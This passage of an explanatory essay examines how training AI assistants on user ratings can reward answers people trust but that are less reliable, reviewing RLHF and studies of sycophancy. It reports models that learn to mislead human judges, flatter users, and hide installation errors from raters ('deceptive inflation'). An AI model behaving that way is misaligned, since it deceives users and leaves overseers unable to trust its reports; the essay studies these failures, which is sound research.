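# What to build alignment targets from when users trust the less reliable answers

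## From user ratings to alignment targets

Developers train AI assistants such as ChatGPT partly on people's opinions of their answers. They collect pairs of answers to the same question, ask people which is better, and adjust the system to produce more of the kind people pick. This works well when people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Some studies suggest that they often cannot, and that users sometimes trust the less accurate answer more. When that happens, a system can please its users more while serving them worse. This raises the question of what the *alignment target* should be, meaning what an AI system should serve or satisfy, as distinct from the data developers use to train it. User approval is the obvious candidate, but there are others.

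On LMArena, a public website, visitors type in a question, read two answers from different AI models and vote for the better one. Surge AI, which sells human-labeled training data and so has a commercial interest in finding fault with free votes, describes a vote on a question about cake pans. One answer equated a 9-inch round pan with a 9-by-13-inch rectangular pan, while the other correctly said that their volumes differ. The round pan has a base of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, so at equal depth the rectangular pan holds nearly twice as much. The voter picked the wrong answer, which Surge AI attributes to its more confident look. This is only one vote, and voting for an answer as "better" is only a rough sign of trusting it. Still, a system that learned from many such votes would learn to answer questions like this one confidently and incorrectly.

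### Trust, reliance and reliability

*Stated trust* is what a user says about how far to rely on an answer or a system. *Reliance* is acting on the answer. *Reliability* is how often a system's answers prove correct, or its advice sound, when someone checks them independently of the user's opinion.

A user's score on a trust questionnaire is a weak guide to whether that user will follow an AI's advice. In *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), 298 people predicted whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out, with advice from a simulated AI that was right in 11 of the cases. Participants who later reported more trust had followed the advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.25. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) reports correlations of about 0.80 to 0.95 between people's trust and their readiness to switch to the AI's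 answer on the next problem. Much of the gap probably comes from method. Srinivasan and Thomason told participants the right answer after every problem, asked about trust each time, and grouped the responses by trust level before correlating them, which averages out differences between people.

Trust is *calibrated* when a system seems as trustworthy to its users as it is. Users can trust a system too much or too little. In part of Srinivasan and Thomason's study, medical doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. So simply lowering trust would lead users to accept fewer wrong answers but reject more correct ones.

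The kind of trust a user has also matters. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) distinguish competence trust, the belief that an assistant can do its job, from alignment trust, the belief that the assistant or its developer has the right motives toward the user. A question about cake pans requires only competence trust. A rating may well mix the two, since a warm answer can make a user feel looked after whether or not it is correct.

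### How a rating becomes a training signal

A *training signal* is the measurable quantity that training pushes a system to increase. The standard way to make one from opinions is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which answer people will prefer. Finally, they have the language model write many answers, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model to write answers that score higher.

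The link between choices and scores is usually the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same question, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 about 95%. In training, the developers start with the known choices and look for the scores that make those choices most probable. If seven people in ten preferred the wrong answer about the pans, the best-fitting scores would put it ahead by the natural logarithm of 7/3, or about 0.85.

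The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 points to every answer's score leaves the predictions unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, therefore describes a reward model as a proxy (a measurable stand-in for something hard to measure) that developers train from comparisons, rather than an absolute measuring device. The formula also has no term for truth. Correctness affects an answer's score only to the extent that it affected somebody's choice, and, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, the person choosing may reward confidence in a wrong answer.

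Optimizing hard for a proxy is risky. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) describes an AI agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by maximizing its score. It circled, collecting points, and never finished the race. This is an example of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Ratings may track quality closely until a model is trained to raise them. Training then rewards anything that raises a rating, whether or not it improves the answer. This is one reason developers usually add a penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point.

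Ratings are only one part of training. Lambert describes RLHF alongside two other methods: instruction tuning, which teaches the model from example answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result, for instance by running tests on code. Developers also write down principles and have an AI model judge answers against them, which is called constitutional AI. Human preferences still have the most influence over style and open-ended advice, where no program can determine the right answer. Users are also likely to find open-ended advice the hardest to check for themselves.

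### The signal and the target

A developer can train on ratings without believing that high ratings are the goal. A medical example makes it easier to see what the goal might be. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took real questions from a website where doctors answer patients, and had a language model answer them too. One person asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which is treated by draining the air around the lung through a tube. The AI's answer was that surgery might help, but without any guarantee.

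Gabriel lists six things an AI system could align with, moving from each to the next by raising objections. It could follow *instructions*, doing what the user literally says. Both answers do this, since both address the question, but literal obedience can go wrong, as it did when King Midas was granted his wish that everything he touched turn to gold. It could serve *expressed intentions*, doing what the user means. The patient presumably intends to get rid of the trapped air. But an intention can rest on a mistake, as it would if the patient had intended to arrange the surgery.

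The system could instead work from *revealed preferences*, what a person's behavior suggests they want. Behavioral data are plentiful and economists have long worked with them, but the same behavior can fit many different sets of wants. People also choose things that harm them, wish harm on others, or come to want less because they have had little. *Informed preferences*, what the user would want if rational and well informed, remove some of these errors. A patient who understood the collapsed lung would be unlikely to ask for the surgery. But nobody can observe informed preferences directly, so someone has to estimate them by correcting the observed ones, and a rational, well-informed person can still want something harmful.

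That leads Gabriel to *interests*, what is objectively good for the person, such as health, security and relationships. This would stop an AI system from helping people to hurt themselves, but it could still help someone steal when theft is in that person's interest. The last candidate is *values*, meaning that the system does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it. Gabriel favors this one but grants that it raises the question of whose values count. He proposes looking for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection.

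A rating is a *stated preference*, what someone says they like when asked, usually before acting on the answer. It is evidence about several of Gabriel's targets but is not one of them. How good that evidence is depends on how ratings correlate with reliability.

### What counts as an inversion

An *inversion* is a negative correlation between stated trust and reliability across a set of answers, systems or users. For single answers, which are either right or wrong, this means people trust the wrong ones more on average. For systems, it means the less accurate ones tend to be trusted more. For users, it means those who trust more tend to receive less reliable answers.

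None of these implies the others. The table gives two invented cases, each with a better and a worse system. Each system gives 100 answers, and trust is measured on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Case | System | Right answers | Trust in right answers | Trust in wrong answers | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors sound confident | Better | 90 | 7 | 8 | 7.1 |
| | Worse | 60 | 4 | 5 | 4.4 |
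| Worse system is friendlier | Better | 90 | 5 | 3 | 4.8 |
| | Worse | 60 | 8 | 6 | 7.2 |

When errors sound confident, users trust wrong answers more than right ones within each system, yet they rightly trust the better system more. Across all 200 answers pooled together, the right ones score slightly higher, at 5.8 against 5.6. When the worse system is friendlier, users can tell right answers from wrong ones within each system but still prefer the worse system. Whether this also produces an inversion across users depends on which systems each person uses. The most trusting people get the worst answers if each person keeps to one system, but if everyone uses both equally, reliability does not differ between users and so cannot correlate with trust.

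Real user-level data are just as sensitive to the mix of right and wrong answers. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment in which people looked up information with a chatbot, more trusting participants were less likely to reach the correct answer when the chatbot was wrong and more likely to when it was right. Whether trusting people do worse overall therefore depends on how often the chatbot errs. The experiment measured the accuracy of participants' final answers, which is closely related to reliability but not the same.

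For RLHF, comparisons between answers to the same question matter most, because the Bradley–Terry formula takes these as input. Even in these comparisons, users can sometimes prefer a wrong answer while still favoring the more reliable source overall. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) asked 12 programmers to compare answers from an early ChatGPT with human answers from a programming forum. The programmers preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, sometimes when it was wrong, and praised its thoroughness and polish. Overall, both their preferences and their ratings of correctness leaned toward the human answers.

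Results need similarly careful wording. In *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026), people trusted the better of two answers more in only 84 of 300 comparisons. The other 216 include ties, and the worse answer was thinly sourced or incomplete, so it could still be correct.

Zero correlation between trust and reliability is a separate case. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave some participants an assistant that always argued for the right answer and others one that always argued for the wrong answer. Participants who never learned the correct answers went along with the wrong assistant 48% of the time and the right one 38%, a gap that Jones and colleagues treat as no difference. Once participants learned the correct answers, they went along with the wrong assistant 21% of the time and the right one 67%. Without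 feedback, then, people's behavior held almost no information about which assistant deserved their trust. The study measured reliance, but the lesson also applies to ratings.

Trust can also be too high without being inverted. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) defines *false trust* as the share of wrong answers among those a user judges correct. The AI in that experiment was right half the time, so a participant who believed every answer would have had 50% false trust. That trust would not have been inverted, because trust that never varies cannot correlate with accuracy. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) found a hint of such excess trust. Participants' trust rose by an average of 0.45 points when the researchers revealed that an answer was correct and fell by 1.42 when they revealed that it was wrong, so initial trust was apparently much closer to what a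 correct answer deserves than to what a wrong one does.

Excess trust can seriously harm a person who acts on it. It matters less for a reward model that uses only the differences between ratings, because an equal excess on every answer cancels out. If users' trust is uncorrelated with reliability, training favors qualities unrelated to correctness. A higher rating indicates a less reliable answer, on average, only when the correlation is negative.

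### Four sources for a target

*User ratings* come from the person with the problem and are cheap and quick to collect. The patient with air under the skin would rate the answer after reading it, before any treatment.

*Reflective endorsement* is the approval a person gives, or would give, after learning the relevant facts and thinking them over. The patient is still the judge, but only after someone has explained the collapsed lung.

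*Expert judgment* relies on people trained to spot errors that users miss, such as the four physicians who graded the AI's answers for Shekar and colleagues. They could say "yes", "maybe" or "no" when asked whether an answer was accurate, and three "maybes" out of four were enough to put it in the low-accuracy group.

*Downstream outcomes* are what happens after the conversation because someone acted on the answer. In this case, they are whether the lung re-expands and the trapped air goes away. These outcomes take time to appear and also depend on luck and other causes, and someone still has to decide which ones matter.

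## What studies of AI users find about trust and reliability

User ratings are the cheapest of these four sources to collect, so it matters how often users rate the less reliable answer higher. Studies of AI users disagree about this. In some, people trust worse advice more, while in others their trust is unrelated to quality or they slightly favor the better answer. Few studies measure both stated trust and reliability. Many measure approval or whether people followed the advice, and some compare flattering advice with candid advice rather than wrong answers with right ones.

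### Reversals

The clearest cases of users trusting less reliable answers come from advice about quarrels. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (*Science*, 2026) studied *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. Across 11 leading models, AI endorsed what users had done 49% more often than humans did, even when the users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. The paper reports three experiments with 2,405 people. An earlier version with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments with 1,604 people in more detail.

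In one of these, 804 people each read a dilemma from a Reddit forum where writers ask whether they have behaved badly. The researchers chose cases in which the forum had ruled against the writer but the AI model GPT-4o had sided with the writer. Participants read an AI reply that either took the writer's side or agreed with the forum, then answered questions as though they were the writer. Those who read the supportive reply rated themselves about 2 points closer to "in the right" on a 7-point scale and were 28% less willing to apologize or otherwise make amends.

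In the other experiment, 800 people talked to a chatbot about a real quarrel they had had. The researchers had set the chatbot either to endorse the user about as often as commercial models do or to hold back. The endorsing version again left people about 1 point surer that they were right and 10% less willing to make amends.

Participants preferred the version that had this effect on them. In both experiments, they rated the supportive replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the AI more and said they were more likely to return to it. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence flatters users into bad behavior*, a news report on the research, adds that people often described the flattering AI as fair and honest. They apparently mistook the AI's agreement for objectivity, which would explain why they did not discount it. A warmer tone did not change the chatbot's influence, which therefore seems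 to have come from the endorsement itself.

Whether people trusted the less reliable answers here depends on what counts as good advice. In the experiment with the Reddit dilemmas, the forum's verdict is a rough standard, and people placed more trust in the reply that contradicted it. But that verdict is the majority view of strangers who had heard one side of the story. In the experiment with real quarrels, no outsider judged who was at fault, and the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous and fairly mild conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologize. The experiment does show that an AI can gain trust by taking its users' side without knowing whether they are in the right.

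Each participant also saw only one kind of reply. In the side-by-side comparisons that RLHF uses, a flattering reply might look worse next to a candid one, or raters might prefer it by a wider margin.

The effect seems to last for weeks. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 1,364 people spent three weeks discussing personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or using no AI. People generally preferred to take advice from friends and family, but the sycophantic AI reduced that preference by 0.37 points on a 7-point scale compared with the neutral one, which is a small effect. Feeling understood statistically accounted for more than half of it, while greater certainty did not explain it. That sounds more like alignment trust than competence trust.

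These experiments used chatbots that researchers had adjusted for the purpose. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, instead studied ordinary use of Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors work. They looked for *disempowerment potential*, meaning signs that a conversation could leave users with false beliefs, or that users were handing over moral judgments or personal decisions to the AI. Even the most common severe kind, potential for false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations.

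The researchers had an AI model classify more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. This held across topics, whether the potential concerned false beliefs, moral judgments or personal decisions.

A conversation can have disempowerment potential even when the AI's answers are accurate, though. Someone who asks for the wording of a breakup message and sends it unchanged may count as handing over a decision even if the message is good. The less disempowering reply is also sometimes a refusal or a question, which people can dislike for ordinary reasons.

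A smaller set of conversations comes closer to testing reliability, because the transcripts show harm that had apparently already happened. In some, users had adopted false beliefs, such as that intelligence agencies were watching them, and had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result. These conversations got more approval than average. In others, users had acted on the AI's words or accepted its moral verdicts against their own values, and many said they regretted it. These got much less approval than average. Harm therefore lowered the ratings only when users had noticed it.

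The conversations with false beliefs are probably the closest anyone has found to an inversion in everyday use. But the finding relies on an AI model's reading of transcripts and on ratings from users who chose to leave them, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more sober reply.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model gives such replies high scores. They used an AI model to write 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used the reward model to pick the highest-scoring answers. Picking the best answer from a larger batch imitates harder training, so the share of disempowering replies among the picks should grow with batch size if the reward model favors them. The share barely rose or fell. Anthropic had trained this reward model to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. Its scores apparently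 did not reflect the full bias of the thumbs-up data, but they did little to discourage disempowering replies either.

### No relation

The four experiments by Jones and colleagues provide the most thorough evidence that people's reliance on an AI can be unrelated to its quality. The always-wrong assistant's 10-point lead among participants without feedback is only weak evidence that people rely more on a less accurate assistant. The comparison covered just 97 people, and a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 35% of the time if the assistant's record made no difference.

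Participants in each experiment first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each. On the first four, a helpful assistant always argued for the correct answer and an unhelpful one for the wrong answer. On the fifth, both kinds argued against the participant's original answer. The table shows how many participants switched to the assistant's answer on the fifth question in the first three experiments.

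| Experiment | Did participants learn the correct answers? | Original answer to the fifth question | Switched, after four correct arguments | Switched, after four wrong arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Unsure | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | No | Unsure | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | Confident and correct | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | No | Confident and correct | 38% | 48% |

In the third experiment, participants started with the correct answer, so every switch was a mistake. The 67% who switched after learning that the assistant had been right four times had good reason to trust it, but that trust made them easier to mislead.

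Participants' opinions of the assistants were somewhat more accurate than their behavior, which matters because RLHF collects opinions. In the second experiment, where participants didn't learn the correct answers, they rated on a 7-point scale how often the assistant had been wrong. They gave the helpful assistant 3.0 and the unhelpful one 4.0, a statistically significant difference. They also gave 4.0 to an assistant that had been wrong only half the time, so they could tell that an assistant was unreliable but not how unreliable. When they rated how likely they would be to follow the assistant's advice in a real situation, the helpful one scored 4.5 and the unhelpful one 3.9, a difference that could be due to chance. In the first experiment, where participants did learn the answers, the scores were 4.1 and 2.5. Without feedback, stated trust was at best weakly related to reliability, though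 the helpful assistant still scored higher.

The assistants in these experiments were instructed to persuade, and they nearly always made false statements when arguing for a wrong answer. Assistants in ordinary use mostly make mistakes by accident, and those mistakes may be easier or harder to spot. Most participants were students, and none earned anything extra for being right.

Users can also approve of advice that doesn't affect what they do, so a developer who goes by ratings would count it as a success. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants preferred the AI's advice to a human's, but neither kind changed their behavior when a reward was at stake. Compared with people who received no advice, they also showed no statistically significant increase in confidence in their decisions.

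### Positive relations

Several studies find that people favor correct answers, though often not by much. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* describes an experiment in which 359 people could consult a chatbot while answering questions. Those who did followed its correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time. If half of a chatbot's answers were wrong, 46% of the answers accepted by people who behaved like this would be wrong, only slightly less than the 50% for someone who believed everything.

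Similarly, Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues found in *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption* that users generally trusted accurate AI health answers more than inaccurate ones, but that the link between trust and accuracy weakened as people learned to depend on the AI.

The best reason to doubt that users usually trust the less reliable answers comes from a much broader experiment. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave about 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as estimating a tax bill, sharing money with a stranger or choosing how much to invest. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either without help or after talking for about three minutes with one of two chatbots. One resembled ChatGPT, and the other was a version instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. Both chatbots were sycophantic,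 with 62% of the considerations raised by the ordinary one and 77% of those raised by the other supporting the participant's leaning.

The ordinary chatbot moved people away from their initial leanings, although 82% of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected it to push people further in the direction they already leaned. Without a chatbot, the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions were about one standard deviation apart, and talking to the ordinary chatbot closed roughly a fifth of that gap. It also reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. The more sycophantic version left the gap about the same. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the ordinary chatbot, though agreeable, still mentioned enough things that people had overlooked to change some minds.

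Moving away from a first leaning is not always an improvement. If someone gives less money to a stranger after a chat, nobody can say whether that was the better decision. The results on accuracy and on participants' opinions of the chatbots are more useful for studying the link between ratings and reliability. On a 5-point scale, participants rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though that difference could be due to chance. The more sycophantic version also seems to have reduced errors less, although this difference was not significant in every analysis.

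The ratings only slightly favored the better chatbot. The difference between newer and older models was clearer, with GPT-5.2 scoring 0.18 points higher on usefulness than GPT-4o. Participants did not rate their trust in either chatbot, but they reported how certain they were of their own decisions. The more sycophantic version raised that certainty more than the ordinary one did, so a developer who used certainty as the training signal might pick the worse chatbot.

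These results may conflict less with those of Cheng and colleagues than they seem to. In Cheng and colleagues' study, people preferred a chatbot about as agreeable as commercial models to a less agreeable one. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, people slightly preferred a typical chatbot to a more agreeable one. Both findings would make sense if people like validation only up to a point, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already be near the amount users like best. They tested 54 other models and found that all raised more supporting than opposing considerations, with no significant upward trend since 2024. If current models are near that preferred amount, a developer who made a typical model much more flattering would get lower user ratings, but so would one who made it more candid.

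Users can also notice flattery and trust a model less because of it. In an early experiment reported in *Flattering to Deceive*, Carro (2024) found that people who could check a model's answers trusted a sycophantic version less than the standard one, judging by both what they said and whether they kept using it.

The effect of flattery on trust also depends on its form. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with one of four chatbots. The chatbot either kept to a balanced view or shifted toward the user's opinion, and it spoke either neutrally or with a lot of praise. Shifting toward the user's opinion made the chatbot seem less authentic and lowered trust when it praised users, but made it seem more authentic and raised trust when it spoke neutrally.

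People apparently became suspicious when the chatbot both praised and agreed with them, but not when it only agreed. This is not strictly an inversion, because there is no single correct verdict on self-driving cars. But the neutral version gained trust by taking whatever view its user already held, which gave the user no reason to be more confident in that view. Users may therefore give lower ratings to conspicuous flattery, like that of the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew, and higher ratings to a quieter kind.

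Praise may work differently when the adviser disagrees. Jones and colleagues looked at conversations in which the AI argued against the participant's answer. When the AI's first message included flattery, the odds that the participant would be persuaded were about 2.5 times as high as when it didn't. Flattery may not have caused the difference, since the researchers did not assign it at random.

### What seems to decide the sign

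Feedback has the best evidence behind it. In their third experiment, Jones and colleagues randomly chose which participants would learn the correct answers, and the assistant's record made a detectable difference only to those participants. Sharma and colleagues found a split between regret and false belief that fits this pattern, since users who regret sending a message have learned something about the advice, unlike users who still hold a false belief.

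Even under good conditions, feedback doesn't always stop people from trusting an unreliable assistant. In the first experiment, when participants were unsure about a question, 61% switched to the answer of an assistant that had just been wrong four times in a row. Outside the laboratory, feedback is often late or missing.

The evidence on personal stakes is less direct, because it comes from comparing studies that also differ in other ways. Cheng and colleagues studied questions about whether the user had behaved badly, and people trusted the more flattering adviser. Most tasks in the other experiments did not involve judging the participant. A moral subject alone does not seem to be enough to explain the difference, since Conlon and Schwardmann found much the same effects on moral tasks as on others. Trust may depend instead on whether the user wants a particular answer to be true. Conlon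 and Schwardmann's participants were less likely to ask for the chatbot's help with moral tasks than with others, and more likely to ask when there was a correct answer to find.

Financial stakes give people a reason to want the correct answer but do not help them recognize it. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports on an experiment by researchers at three French and Italian universities. When AI advice was available, accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, while confidence rose from 30% to 76%. The share of people willing to answer "I don't know" dropped from 44% to 3%. Paying participants barely helped. The AI must have been wrong on most of these questions for accuracy to fall so far, so the figures apply to people consulting an AI on its weak points, not to AI advice in general.

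Prior knowledge helps people resist wrong answers, at least when they are sure of what they know. Jones and colleagues pooled their experiments and compared how often the AI persuaded people when arguing for true and for false answers. It succeeded more often with true answers, by about 1 percentage point among participants who had been 50% confident in their original answer and about 17 points among those who had been 90% confident. Nearly all of this increase came from participants who had been right. The AI persuaded about 82% of them to abandon a correct answer at 50% confidence, and about 60% at 90% confidence. This analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating.

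Participants gave only 21% of their original answers with at least 90% confidence, and even of those, 45% were wrong. Participants who rated themselves as more expert in a subject answered more questions correctly but were no better at resisting the AI's arguments. Those who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat better at resisting them. People tend to ask an AI about things they do not already know, so many of the ratings that developers collect probably come from users who would struggle to spot a wrong answer.

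## How training on ratings widens the gap, and why reversing the sign fails

Among the answers a model happens to write, the accurate ones are often clearer and better organized, so a rater who picks the clearer answer will often pick the accurate one. Training the model to win such comparisons gradually breaks this correlation, as Goodhart's law predicts.

Raters rarely check everything in an answer, so one that looks correct can score as well as one that is correct. Looking correct is also usually easier to learn. To compare the volumes of two cake pans, a model has to get the geometry right, which helps with few other questions, while a confident tone helps with nearly all of them. Training reinforces whatever came with a high score, so the model quickly learns to sound confident, while its geometry improves slowly, if at all. Eventually its wrong answers are as clear and confident as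 its right ones, and raters can no longer use those cues to tell them apart.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes a habit more common. Let g be 1 when an answer agrees with a user's false belief and 0 when it corrects it. Let r be the reward model's score and β the strength of training. For light training,

change in the rate of agreement ≈ β × cov(g, r)

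where cov is the covariance across the answers the model gave before training. It is positive when agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. Under stronger training the highest-scoring answers count for more, so a few flattering answers with exceptional scores can make agreement more common even where corrections score higher on average.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor agreement with a user's wrong guess. They took factual questions, added a wrong guess to each, and had a model write 64 answers endorsing the guess and 64 correcting it. Public reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had another model answer each question many times and kept the answer with the highest score. Picking from larger batches made agreement more common on questions where the reward favored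 it and less common on the rest.

So a reward model can favor corrections on most questions and still make a model more sycophantic on many of them. Opposite effects like these might also explain why Sharma and colleagues saw little overall change when they ran a similar test on Anthropic's reward model.

Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that the bias is worst when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, because that person is the most likely to share the misconception. If they are right, LMArena votes and users' thumbs-up data are worse training material than the judgments of hired raters who did not write the questions.

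*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy. It argues that asking "which response is better?" reduces everything a rater cares about to one choice, which still partly reflects whether the response agrees with the user. The paper is right that more data is not enough, since the bias in Shapira and colleagues' analysis remains even with unlimited data. But it does not show that comparisons cannot help. The reward models in Shapira and colleagues' experiment still favored the correction on most questions, and raters with more time or better information would make different choices.

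### More convincing, but no more correct

In the best-known test of this process on human judges, Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small models on two tasks and compared people's verdicts on the models' work before and after training (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024). In the first task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage several thousand words long and argued for its choice, and judges had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, the model wrote a program, and judges had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could write and run their own tests, and correct verdicts earned them more money.

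Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the first task, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, as LMArena was then called. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Source of the reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs that judges accepted |
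|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions | Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs | Two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely moved in any of the three. In the first row, the judges ended up doing worse than chance. This result shows that approval had become nearly useless for telling whether the model had improved. It does not by itself prove an inversion, because anyone who believes most of what a mostly wrong model argues will do worse than chance.

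The judges' comments and the outputs show how this happened. Before training, judges could often tell the model was wrong because it defended one answer and then the other, or invented evidence unrelated to the question. Afterwards its arguments were consistent and its invented statistics looked authoritative. Its programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so judges had to rely on running tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the judges wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program was more readable and passed 58.3% of the full set, but it failed the judges' first test.

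The judges' carelessness does not explain the results, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The training procedure itself was not at fault either, because models that Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness became more accurate and misled people far less when they were wrong.

The programming result, which showed the largest rise in approval, is only indirect evidence about ratings because the model was not trained on them. Wen and colleagues did not have enough human verdicts to train a reward model for programs, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests. It correlated with the judges' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as the judges' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

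The models had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even for 2024, so the exact figures probably do not carry over to current systems. The time limits were also tight, though Wen and colleagues note that people who rate chatbots in public often spend only about a minute doing so.

### Raters who see only part of the work

Wen and colleagues' judges could at least look at everything the model had produced. People who delegate a task to an AI agent often see only its final report or a log of what it did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what training on such people's ratings leads to. If s is everything that happened, G(s) its true value, o what the rater saw, and B(s | o) the probability the rater gives to s after seeing o, then the standard method trains the model to maximize

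G_obs(o) = Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

with the sum running over everything that might have happened. This is the value the work appears to have, given what the rater saw.

Lang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that installs two pieces of software. When the second installation fails, the assistant can let the error message appear in the log or suppress it. A rater who finds nothing about the second program in the log cannot tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried. If the rater considers hiding unlikely enough, the assistant scores best by hiding its errors. Lang and colleagues call it *deceptive inflation* when a model raises its apparent score by making people overestimate its work.

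Suspicious raters cause the opposite problem. In another example, a successful installation prints no message, and the rater takes the silence to mean that the assistant skipped the job. So the assistant learns to print a long log that the rater would rather not read. This is *overjustification*, in which the model does less valuable work to avoid looking worse than it is. Lang and colleagues proved that when the behavior that looks best isn't actually the best, the model must show at least one of these two faults. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater. Telling raters to be more skeptical may therefore only replace one fault with the other.

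Developers could do better if they knew what each rater had seen and believed, because they could then infer the rater's values from the ratings. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated rater in four versions of the installation examples where the standard method had failed. This approach found the best behavior in three, although they attributed one of those successes to luck. Some information is missing from the ratings, however. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant switched off error messages, so no number of ratings can show how much the rater minds having them switched off.

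These are toy examples, and real raters' beliefs are much harder to write down. Lang and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues as evidence that deceptive inflation also happens with real people.

### How much training a rating can bear

A developer might hope to avoid this by stopping training early, while ratings still track quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured when the damage begins. Because human labels were too expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimized a language model against the smaller models, and tracked how the gold model scored the results.

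The smaller reward model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues described the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the language model's answers have moved from those it gave before training:

- picking the best of n answers: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

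Here α sets the early gains, and β sets how quickly they turn into losses. The first curve peaks at d = α/2β, and the entire gain is gone at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted this curve to batches of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for batches of up to 60,000.

Random errors in the reward model would not normally make the true value fall. If the score were the true value plus independent noise of equal variance, and both followed a bell curve, half of every gain in score would be real, and the true value would keep growing. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to the trained model writing answers unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were better in the original data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage. In this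 setup, the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting point only had the effect of stopping early, and did not produce better answers at a given distance.

A later paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), reports a similar rise and fall in methods that train directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

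Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a ceiling on the gain that M comparisons can support:

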